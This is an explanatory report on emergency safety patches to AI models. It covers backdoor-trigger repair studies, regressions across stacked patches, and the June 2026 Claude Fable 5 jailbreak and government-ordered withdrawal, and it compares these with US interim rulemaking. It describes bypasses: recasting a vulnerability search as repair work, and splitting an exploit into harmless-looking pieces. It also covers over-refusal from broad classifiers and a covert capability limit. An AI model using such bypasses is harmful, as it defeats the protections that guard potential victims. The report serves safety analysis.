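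In the main tests on a Llama model tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive, five kinds of tampering made between 95% and 99% of triggered harmful requests succeed. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the success rates only to between 92% and 97%. Gao and colleagues also tried the learned prefix of Arif and colleagues. It reduced one trigger's success rate to 20%, but the other four still worked at least 90% of the time. Patcher lowered all five success rates to 1% or less, and kept them at or below 5% when the researchers tuned the same model for three other tasks.

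They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without training examples that contained the trigger, at least 88% of attacks still succeeded. Training on refusals alone, without the two terms that keep behaviour close to the old model's, stopped the attacks, but accuracy on the film reviews fell from about 93% to 49%, no better than guessing between positive and negative. Testing only the attack would not have revealed this damage, because the model blocked it almost as well as the one trained with the full method.

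Gao and colleagues tested for side effects on a wider range of tasks than Arif and colleagues did. Besides film reviews, they tested grammar, arithmetic and sorting news stories by subject, and accuracy usually fell by only a few points. They also checked that the repair had not weakened the model's resistance to ordinary jailbreaks. But few questions in the accuracy tests resemble harmful requests, so high accuracy is little evidence of whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests that resemble the ones it was repaired to block.

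Deliberately planted triggers are a narrow case, because many jailbreaks exploit general weaknesses in a model's training and don't depend solely on specific words in the prompt. The experiment still shows that a lack of new reports about one prompt is poor evidence that the model has been repaired. When Gao and colleagues planted two separate triggers in the same model, one round of repair could remove the more prominent trigger and leave the other active. They needed a second round to remove it, and a developer who had closed the incident after the first would have no reason to run one.

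### Retesting what is finally released

Developers often change a model's safeguards because testers have broken them, so the test results describe a version that has since been replaced. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that it reproduces, mitigates and retests for jailbreaks that people report. Retesting for the reported attack is necessary, but it covers only the easier half of Peng and colleagues' experiment. To cover the harder half, someone has to adapt the attack to the new safeguards and try it on the exact version that the public will use.

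To test how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content in ordinary use, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.4 Thinking traffic, with identifying details removed. It had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each and labelled the answers automatically. A developer could run the same kind of replay before and after an emergency patch and count the new refusals to see how the patch affects real users. Requests close to the jailbreak may be too rare in a random sample to reveal a problem specific to them, but PatchBench's neighbours would cover them.

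Someone still has to read some of the answers to interpret a test score. OpenAI investigated one score from its GPT-5.5 tests and found that it came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations. A hurried patch trained to improve such a score could teach the model to refuse legitimate translations.

### Several patches in succession

Developers seldom stop at one patch, and Arif and colleagues provide a rare measurement of what happens when patches accumulate. They patched Llama-2-7B for toxic language, then gender bias, then harmful requests, and tested after each stage whether the toxicity patch still worked. In one version of the experiment, they retrained the same prefix at each stage. In another, they left each finished prefix unchanged and added a new one beside it. The table shows the share of test prompts that produced at least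 one toxic text.

| Stage | Same prefix retrained | New prefix added |
|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 100% | 100% |
| After the toxicity patch | 43% | 43% |
| After the gender-bias patch | 58% | 83% |
| After the harmful-request patch | 85% | 93% |

After the last patch, the model gave safe responses to 94% of harmful requests with the retrained prefix and to all of them with the added one, up from 10% before any patch. But most of the earlier repair was lost. The losses after the gender-bias patch occurred even though the researchers had mixed old toxicity examples into the new training to prevent them.

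Keeping the old prefix unchanged did not preserve its effect, because the model responded to the combination of prefixes. CrowdStrike's engineers had the same problem when a new file exposed an old error in the sensor. Averaging separately trained prefixes into one worked even worse. With all three combined, 99% of prompts produced toxic text, and the model responded safely to only 8% of harmful requests, fewer than with no patch.

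The exact percentages are not very reliable because they come from one small, old model and only 120 toxicity prompts. The same toxicity patch left toxicity at 43% here but at 12.5% in the main experiment on the same model. Retrained classifiers and changes to the weights may also interfere with one another less, or in different ways. But a regression from 43% to 85% is too large to ignore, and testing only the newest patch would have missed it. Each new patch therefore needs a test for every fault that earlier patches fixed.

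Over-refusal may also accumulate across patches. One patch that blocks a few harmless questions about poisons might be tolerable, but twenty such patches on different subjects could make a model useless to a pharmacist. PatchBench scores the area around each failure separately. Canesse and colleagues leave the combined effect of many repairs to future work.

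## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a jailbreak fixed under a government order

In June 2026, US officials decided when a patch for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was good enough. Within three days of the model's release, they had learned of a jailbreak, demanded that Anthropic fix it or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls that led the company to switch the model off for everyone. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, government specialists tested it, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic and the officials never publicly agreed on whether the jailbreak had been an emergency.

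### A quick launch and a hidden safeguard

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5 was for a few vetted organisations that defend important software. They have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the service passes it to a weaker model, then Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic said at launch that it had set these classifiers to block broadly so that it could release the model safely and quickly. The classifiers affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but for the time being they sent most biology questions to the weaker model.

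Anthropic did not want Fable to help other companies build leading language models faster, so it made the model less effective at that work. Unlike the other safeguards, this one took effect without notice to the user. Willison quoted the original system card, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

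Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. The changelog in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records the change on 11 June. Requests that trigger this safeguard now go to an Opus model, as they do for hacking and biology. The company's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), is unusually frank about its haste. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner. It called choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

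By the same reasoning, the visible replacement also needed time, but Anthropic said it would start using it that week. The changelog lists the passages Anthropic rewrote but no new test of the safeguard. The reversal was still reasonable, since a flaw in the replacement would mostly have inconvenienced developers or helped a competitor. A day later, the government demanded a change to a safeguard where a mistake could do much more harm.

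### From Amazon's report to the withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

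The main events were as follows, with times in US Eastern Time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to act |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
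| 14 to 16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington, without reaching agreement |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to any foreign national anywhere, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. It did not explicitly tell Anthropic to switch the models off, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, after realising that the order would take the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this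 was the goal.

The jailbreak alone makes it hard to justify withdrawing Mythos 5 as well. Anthropic had already removed that version's cybersecurity restrictions for its vetted users, so they didn't need a jailbreak. The withdrawal took it away from people who were using it to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with known security flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work, it identified several flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

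Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, argued that the finding was minor because the bypass was narrow and the flaws were simple and previously known. It also said that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass, and that the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in the company's tests, three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

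Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the cybersecurity company Luta Security, supported Anthropic. Anthropic had shown her the report to get an outside opinion, for which she told The Atlantic it was not paying (quoted in Willison, 2026). She wrote "It's not a jailbreak" and said that the researchers had used the model for work that defenders need to do (Ma, 2026). In a later post, she added that the researchers had needed several manual steps to turn Fable's answers into scripts for testing the repairs (quoted in Willison, 2026). Other security experts wrote to the administration to say that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

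The administration was more concerned about the capabilities behind the safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass affected the barrier between Fable and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises Sacks's argument that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as comparable threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings, according to Digital Today, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient.

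Sacks and the other officials did not answer Moussouris's technical points directly. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Moussouris's assessment and reported seeing nobody say it was mistaken, but also set out the best reply to it. According to that reply, the researchers may have asked for something harmless, but someone else could use the same technique to ask for something worse. The post makes the point with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, where the important fact is that the bear got out.

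Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't settle that point, because it shows only that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find. Someone could still use the technique to look for flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos can find, and the comparison doesn't show what would happen then. thezvi proposed a simple test on real software containing an unrepaired flaw that Mythos has found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. One person would attack the software using Fable and the bypass, and others would use the weaker models, to see whether Fable's user does better. Anthropic's account of the episode describes no such test. Axios reports that the government ran its own tests but doesn't give their results.

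Anthropic also described the finding more mildly at first. It initially said only that the model had identified flaws, and added the demonstration of an exploit in its account of 30 June. Such a demonstration is much less than a working attack on somebody's network, but Anthropic's own list of activities that Fable should block includes developing exploits. Even so, Anthropic and Moussouris have the stronger case about what Amazon's researchers had shown. The administration was right that a bypass can allow more than its first examples show, but it published no evidence that this one did.

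### Ninety minutes to fix or withdraw

The two sides give different accounts of the afternoon of 12 June. Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 pm and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites another source close to the company, who said Anthropic had never refused to fix the problem.

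These accounts are partly compatible, since Amodei could have been willing to repair the flaw but unwilling to take the model offline while engineers worked on it. In 90 minutes, Anthropic could have switched the model off or perhaps made a classifier stricter, but it could hardly have trained and tested a new one. A demand to "fix or withdraw" on that schedule is in practice a demand to withdraw, unless the developer is prepared to release an almost untested fix.

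A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have followed if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". With hindsight, a voluntary pause of a day or two would have been much less disruptive than losing the model for almost three weeks. Even thezvi, who considered the government's allegation nonsense, thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down while it argued. Anthropic could also have sent a wider range of coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days, since the fallback already existed. But programming was one of Fable's main uses, so this would have affected many paying customers.

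Once the model was offline, nobody could use the jailbreak, so Anthropic had time to fix it properly. The pressure to hurry now came from lost business and from customers who needed the model. The government could have eased some of that pressure by telling Anthropic what would count as a successful repair. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported two possibilities after the first weekend, neither of which an engineer could test a classifier against. Anthropic could make sure that nobody could jailbreak its models, which may be impossible. Otherwise, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said, the company might need to change its attitude until "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

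Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak. Within hours of getting access to Fable's final safeguards, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had produced a jailbreak that worked on single questions. Anthropic knew this but released the model because it expected the safeguards to make serious attacks slow and expensive. It argued that no company could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, which is probably true in Anthropic's sense of "narrow".

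The order may also make people less willing to report jailbreaks. Ma reported a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that AI companies might be less inclined to talk to the government about possible vulnerabilities. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers behind it weren't designed for a public service whose users never receive the model itself. Anthropic complied anyway, and it remained unclear how a court would have ruled.

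### What the new classifier blocked, and who tested it

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

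The 99% figure applies to "the specific technique" that Amazon reported. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of it, and Peng and colleagues' retrained classifiers did less well against altered attacks. Anthropic said that outside experts were still attacking Fable 5 and had found no universal jailbreak, and it opened a programme for researchers to report new jailbreaks. Those efforts could reveal a weakness in the new classifier later, but they don't show how thoroughly anyone had tried variants of Amazon's technique before 1 July.

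The government tested the repair before the public got it, mainly through the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic arrived in Washington wanting to prove it had already fixed the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, and the company made more. Heads of the various agencies then approved the result one by one.

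Anthropic does not mention the rejection in its account. It says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have held both views, since a system can be strong overall and weak at one point. But Anthropic, which reported the praise, needed CAISI's approval, and the unnamed official who reported the rejection belonged to the administration that had ordered the shutdown. Neither account specifies which attacks the testers tried, how many variants they used, or whether they measured the effect on harmless requests.

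If the official's account is right, independent testers examined the model while it was offline and found a weakness that Anthropic had missed or underestimated. X's users had no such protection in January 2026, when reporters tested each restriction on Grok's image editing only after X had announced it.

When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service sends it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests. A user may therefore still get much the same help with the examples in Amazon's report. The classifier adds protection only where the technique could get something from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 cannot provide, and nobody has shown publicly that it could. The extra blocks also affect programmers with harmless requests. Experiments on quick fixes suggest that the requests most like the attack are affected most, which in this case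 means requests to find and repair bugs.

### Anthropic's scale for the severity of a jailbreak

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because the two sides had no agreed way of measuring how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In July, Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers hacking only. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes:

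- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for help at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** measures how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
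- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret, can score 0.

The assessors add up the scores and convert the total to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

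Assessors may use their judgement to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if attackers could combine it with another open one. This is a sensible rule for a company that grades its own products, because managers who dislike a result cannot lower it afterwards. They could still influence the four scores, and the first, capability gain, matters most. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. The draft doesn't make clear whether assessors can still use their judgement to raise the level after that.

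Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging program used by a huge number of online services. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Two versions are set in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool can find it, and the jailbreak is severe. The third is set today, when every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain and the level are both zero. SecurityBrief concludes that the same behaviour can deserve different ratings at different times.

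A rating can also go up when a technique leaks, because a technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores nothing for discoverability but may get the full score once it is public. Something like this happened in June, when the public argument made the Fable technique easier to find. By 16 June, reporters and bloggers had printed the wording that Amazon's researchers used. This did no immediate harm because Fable was offline, but a developer arguing in public about a jailbreak that still works would be in a worse position.

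Amazon's finding would score CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, since weaker models could do everything in the report. Sacks would presumably have scored the capability gain by what Mythos can do. The score therefore depends most on the question that divided the two sides, and the scale doesn't specify who chooses the tasks for measuring the gain. If assessors try a technique only on easy flaws, it will score zero even if it would also work on much harder ones. Before they give a zero, they should have to try the technique on tasks that weaker models cannot do.

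### The CNAS proposal

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its own four axes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Three of them closely match Anthropic's.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| What can an attacker now do that was out of reach before? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
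| How wide a range of requests does the technique work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can other people get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Does it work for one answer, a conversation or a long task? | No separate axis | Depth |

Recording a jailbreak's depth, or how far into a task it works, is also useful for models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. When AISI tested Fable 5 before the launch, its staff needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it through a complete long task. Recording only "jailbroken within hours" would have left out most of what AISI learned.

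The two proposals differ more in who does the rating. Anthropic describes a shared standard that developers would use to rate findings and explain them to governments. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process in which they receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, and rate the severity. This would have supplied the two kinds of evidence that were hardest to find in June: an independent comparison with other models and a test of how far the technique could reach. But CNAS doesn't assign scores or explain how to combine its four axes, so officials could still disagree about the result.

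Neither proposal gives a full set of deadlines. CNAS recommends responding faster and more forcefully to higher risks, with options from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, but it doesn't specify a number of hours or days. Anthropic commits to a response time only for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. For these, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming the severity. It sets no time limit for that confirmation, which could take longer than the first repair. It also announced a team to monitor its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, which should help it read reports sooner.

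Anthropic doesn't appear to have revised the scale since July, and in late November 2026 it still called the framework an early draft on its page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, refers to the July version and repeats its four axes. In the card, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This does not rule out jailbreaks at the high level, for which the company has promised no response time.

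### How Anthropic later loosened Fable's safeguards

Anthropic relaxed the biology restrictions first. These dated from the launch and were unrelated to the government's order, but they too were temporary. Anthropic had adopted them because refining the classifier before release would have delayed the model by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). On 7 August, it introduced a narrower classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable could now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but it still sent professional questions about subjects such as virology and toxicology to a weaker model.

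Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked internal and external experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It gave no figure for how often the classifier missed such requests, and it mentioned no outside red team or government test. The change let through most of the biology questions the classifier had been blocking. Anthropic may have done more than it described, but on the published record, this change received less independent testing than the June repair, which two government agencies had examined.

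It should arguably have been the other way round. Users complain when a classifier blocks too much, but the people who benefit when it blocks too little have reason not to report it. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere, whereas it regarded Amazon's technique as almost harmless.

The commitments Anthropic made to the government on 30 June, which built on an executive order of 2 June, don't clearly cover loosening a classifier on an existing model. Anthropic promised early access to new models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that the government can test them.

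Anthropic changed the cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The new model may look for vulnerabilities in the source code that programmers write, for any user, and may write inputs that demonstrate a flaw. The safeguards still block searches of the compiled programs that computers run, because attackers are more likely to have only those. Less than three months earlier, the government had forced Fable 5, a less capable model, offline after Amazon's researchers used a jailbreak to get it to do something very similar, finding flaws in source code and demonstrating one of them.

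In July, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards aimed to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not find. The September policy instead depends on whether the user has the source code, which Anthropic considers a better sign that the user is a defender. There is a good case for that, since defenders usually have their own source code, but attackers can read open-source software too. The card's cybersecurity chapter doesn't mention the June order or whether the officials who had demanded a stricter classifier accepted the new policy.

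Anthropic published much more evidence about the safeguards of Fable 5.1 than about the June repair. It ran an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the model per attempt and start again from an earlier point whenever it was blocked. Fable 5.1 proved about as robust as Fable 5. Three contractors also tested the safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and obtained no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did obtain one by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps.
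- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got the model to identify flaws in single files of code, which the policy allows, but no working exploits. In a separate test of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, it got useful information for two.

This testing came with the release of a new model, so the looser policy went through Anthropic's normal process rather than a shortened one. The published information therefore shows more review for relaxing the cybersecurity restriction than for imposing it. But Anthropic hired all three testers, and the chapter lists no government agency among them. CAISI and the NSA may have tested Fable 5.1 without Anthropic mentioning it in the chapter. If they didn't, the agencies that had insisted on the restriction played no part in checking the looser policy.

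It is also hard to tell what happened to the June classifier. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* gives the company's figure as a 60% reduction in false positives. Fable 5 did not have the emergency classifier at launch, so that comparison cannot show how many extra requests the classifier blocked in July and August. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to keep refining the classifier but set no date for deciding whether users still needed it.

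## US agency rules issued without prior notice: how often review afterwards happens

There are no public figures on how often AI developers later review emergency changes such as Anthropic's June classifier. US federal agencies can also act quickly, by putting a rule into effect first and taking public comments afterwards. Auditors found that agencies completed this process for less than half of the major rules issued this way between 2013 and early 2025.

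### The normal process and the good cause exception

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make, change or repeal a regulation must normally publish a proposal, let the public comment, and answer the significant comments when it issues the final rule. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later.

A US agency may skip proposing a rule and taking public comments if it finds "good cause" to think these steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish that finding with a brief statement of its reasons. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) quotes an example from a 1947 government manual, in which aviation regulators learn from a crash investigation that a safety rule must change at once.

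An agency that claims good cause often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. This is close to an emergency change to an AI model that is reviewed afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), agencies often follow the comments with a replacement rule that answers them. But they generally have no duty to answer, and the interim rule stays in force if they never do.

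For uncontroversial changes, agencies can use a direct final rule instead. The agency publishes the rule with a future starting date and withdraws it if anyone sends an adverse comment. An interim final rule stays in effect despite objections.

### What the Government Accountability Office counted

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has studied these exceptions several times. Its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) examined a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010. Agencies published no proposal for about 35% of major rules, which typically affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, and about 44% of other rules. Among the rules issued without a proposal, agencies claimed good cause for 77% of the major rules and 61% of the others.

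The staff then read 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first proposing them. Agencies cited good cause for 92 of these, but cited an emergency for only 19 of the 92. More often, they said that a law had set a deadline too close to allow comments (36 rules) or had already dictated what the rule must contain (31). These figures show that agencies use the exception mostly for purposes other than emergencies. That isn't evidence of abuse, because it is reasonable to skip comments that could not change anything.

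GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers major interim final rules from 20 January 2013 to 20 January 2025.

| | 2012 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rules examined | 123 major rules without a proposal | 116 major interim final rules |
| Agency claimed good cause | 92 | 82 |
| Agency invited comments afterwards | 77 (63%) | 115 (99%) |
| Agency followed up | 51 of the 77 (66%) | 52 of the 116 (45%) |
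| Agency did not follow up | 26 of the 77 (34%) | 64 of the 116 (55%) |

Much of the increase GAO reports in invitations to comment, from 63% to 99%, probably comes from which rules each study covered. Interim final rules invite comments almost by definition, and the earlier study also included other kinds. The follow-up rates aren't directly comparable either. In 2012 GAO counted a response in any later rule, proposal or notice, while in 2026 it counted only final rules.

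Some of the 64 unfinished rules may not have needed finishing. Thirty of the 116 governed a now-closed pandemic loan programme for small businesses, though GAO doesn't say how many of those 30 went without a final rule. But the pandemic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The American Action Forum, a think tank, found in 2020 that agencies had never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules published since the early 1990s, according to Hart-Curran and Kranz.

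When agencies did return to a rule, they often improved it. In the 2012 study, they received comments on 48 of the 51 rules they followed up, and changed the text of 31, mostly because of the comments. For example, the Department of Homeland Security issued an interim rule on screening air cargo in September 2009, then removed two of its requirements in August 2011 after hearing from the public, which made the rule cheaper to follow. The rules that agencies didn't follow up may not have needed changes as often, since agencies may return first to the rules they know are faulty.

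Agencies had received comments on at least 15 of the 26 rules they did not follow up. One of these rules defined "pre-existing condition" for health insurance and drew 4,627 comments. Agency officials told GAO that the comments had informed later guidance, but the agency had published no response, so commenters could not tell whether anyone had considered their points.

GAO recommended guidance encouraging agencies to respond to comments on rules issued without prior notice. The White House budget office, which would have issued the guidance, disagreed and said the timing and extent of a response should depend on the rule and the agency's resources. The Administrative Conference of the United States, an advisory body, had recommended in 1995 that agencies respond to such comments, but its recommendation was still not binding in 2012.

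The 2026 study also found that rushed rules included less analysis. Only 18 of 55 interim rules responding to the pandemic gave information on costs and benefits, compared with 38 of 41 before the emergency. The loan programme accounts for most of that difference, because none of its 30 rules included the information. Of the other 25 pandemic rules, 18 (72%) did.

### When courts accept a claim of urgency

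People harmed by a rule can ask a court to decide whether the agency had good cause to skip advance notice. Courts treat the exception as "essentially an emergency procedure" and interpret it narrowly. A threat to safety may qualify. An agency may also have good cause if announcing the rule in advance would cause harm, for instance by prompting people to rush to act before it took effect. Comments are "unnecessary" only for minor rules that matter little to the public or the industry.

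An approaching deadline often does not justify skipping public comment, especially if the agency caused the rush. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Department of Energy had postponed efficiency standards without taking comments because the standards were about to take effect. A federal appeals court rejected this reason because the department had created the emergency itself. If an agency's own delay counted as good cause, the agency could avoid comments whenever it liked by starting late. The University of Central Florida has a similar rule for staff who miss the change board's weekly meeting.

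Courts also compare the claimed danger with the agency's own evidence. In September 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) issued an interim final rule that made most foreign-domiciled drivers ineligible for US commercial licences. The agency said public safety could not wait for comments. Two of three D.C. Circuit judges suspended the rule 45 days after publication in *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2025). FMCSA had conceded that it lacked sufficient evidence of a link between a driver's country of domicile and safety. The judges calculated that foreign-domiciled drivers with commercial licences made up about 5% of all commercial licence holders but were involved in about 0.2% of fatal crashes.

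Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, pointed out that the 0.2% was based on five crashes the agency had given as examples, so the true share could be higher. Her stronger argument was that, with advance notice, drivers about to become ineligible would have hurried to get licences. Something similar seemed to have happened before a new training requirement in February 2022, when the number of licences issued nearly doubled in the final month. The majority didn't discuss this in its brief order. Still, a surge would endanger the public only if the applicants were dangerous drivers, which FMCSA had not shown.

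If a claim of good cause fails, the court usually sets the rule aside and the agency has to start again with a proposal. The court can also leave the rule in force while the agency corrects its procedure. Suspending a rule, as in the licence case, is a temporary step before the final judgment. During the suspension, FMCSA considered comments and then published a final rule, *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026), which reaffirmed the interim rule "with minor changes" and took effect on 16 March. The suspension therefore delayed the policy by four months. Opponents have also challenged the final rule.

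### How a later rule can end the challenge

An agency can sometimes avoid a judgment on its claim of urgency by completing the normal process before the court rules. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used an interim final rule to postpone pollution deadlines for steel plants. Environmental groups sued that month, and in December the EPA issued a final rule after taking comments. The D.C. Circuit (2026) dismissed the challenge to the interim rule the following July. The judges wrote that even if the EPA had lacked good cause, "we could provide no meaningful relief". Courthouse News' *DC Circuit lets EPA delay stricter emission standards at steel mills* reported that they upheld the postponement itself. Steel companies benefited from the interim rule for five months, and no court decided whether the EPA was entitled to issue it without comments.

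The Congressional Research Service notes that courts may also treat the lack of prior comments as a harmless error if the agency takes comments afterwards. This gives agencies a reason to complete the review, which is useful because many don't. But it also means an agency loses little by declaring an emergency without justification, as long as it takes the comments in time. A developer would create the same incentive if it later reviewed only whether a patch had worked, and not whether there had been an emergency.

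In one case, the EPA reconsidered its own claim of urgency. In July 2025 it delayed standards for coke ovens, calling the deadlines infeasible. It withdrew the delay later that year because it no longer believed that plants faced significant immediate difficulties. President Donald Trump then exempted all the plants for two years under a different law, which also did not require public comment.

### The April 2025 memorandum

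In an April memorandum (White House, 2025), Trump directed agencies to repeal "facially unlawful regulations" that conflicted with ten recent Supreme Court decisions. He told them to skip notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed it. He argued that the exception would apply because keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and because comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling legally requires the repeal.

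Eli Nachmany, in *"Good Cause" to Deregulate*, defends the memorandum as a quick way to bring agencies back within the limits set by Congress. That aim is fair if the rules are unlawful, but comments can help show whether they are. Another problem is that Trump's first reason concerns the rule, while the Act's test is whether the *procedure* would be contrary to the public interest. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that the second reason is only an assertion that comments would be useless, which courts routinely reject.

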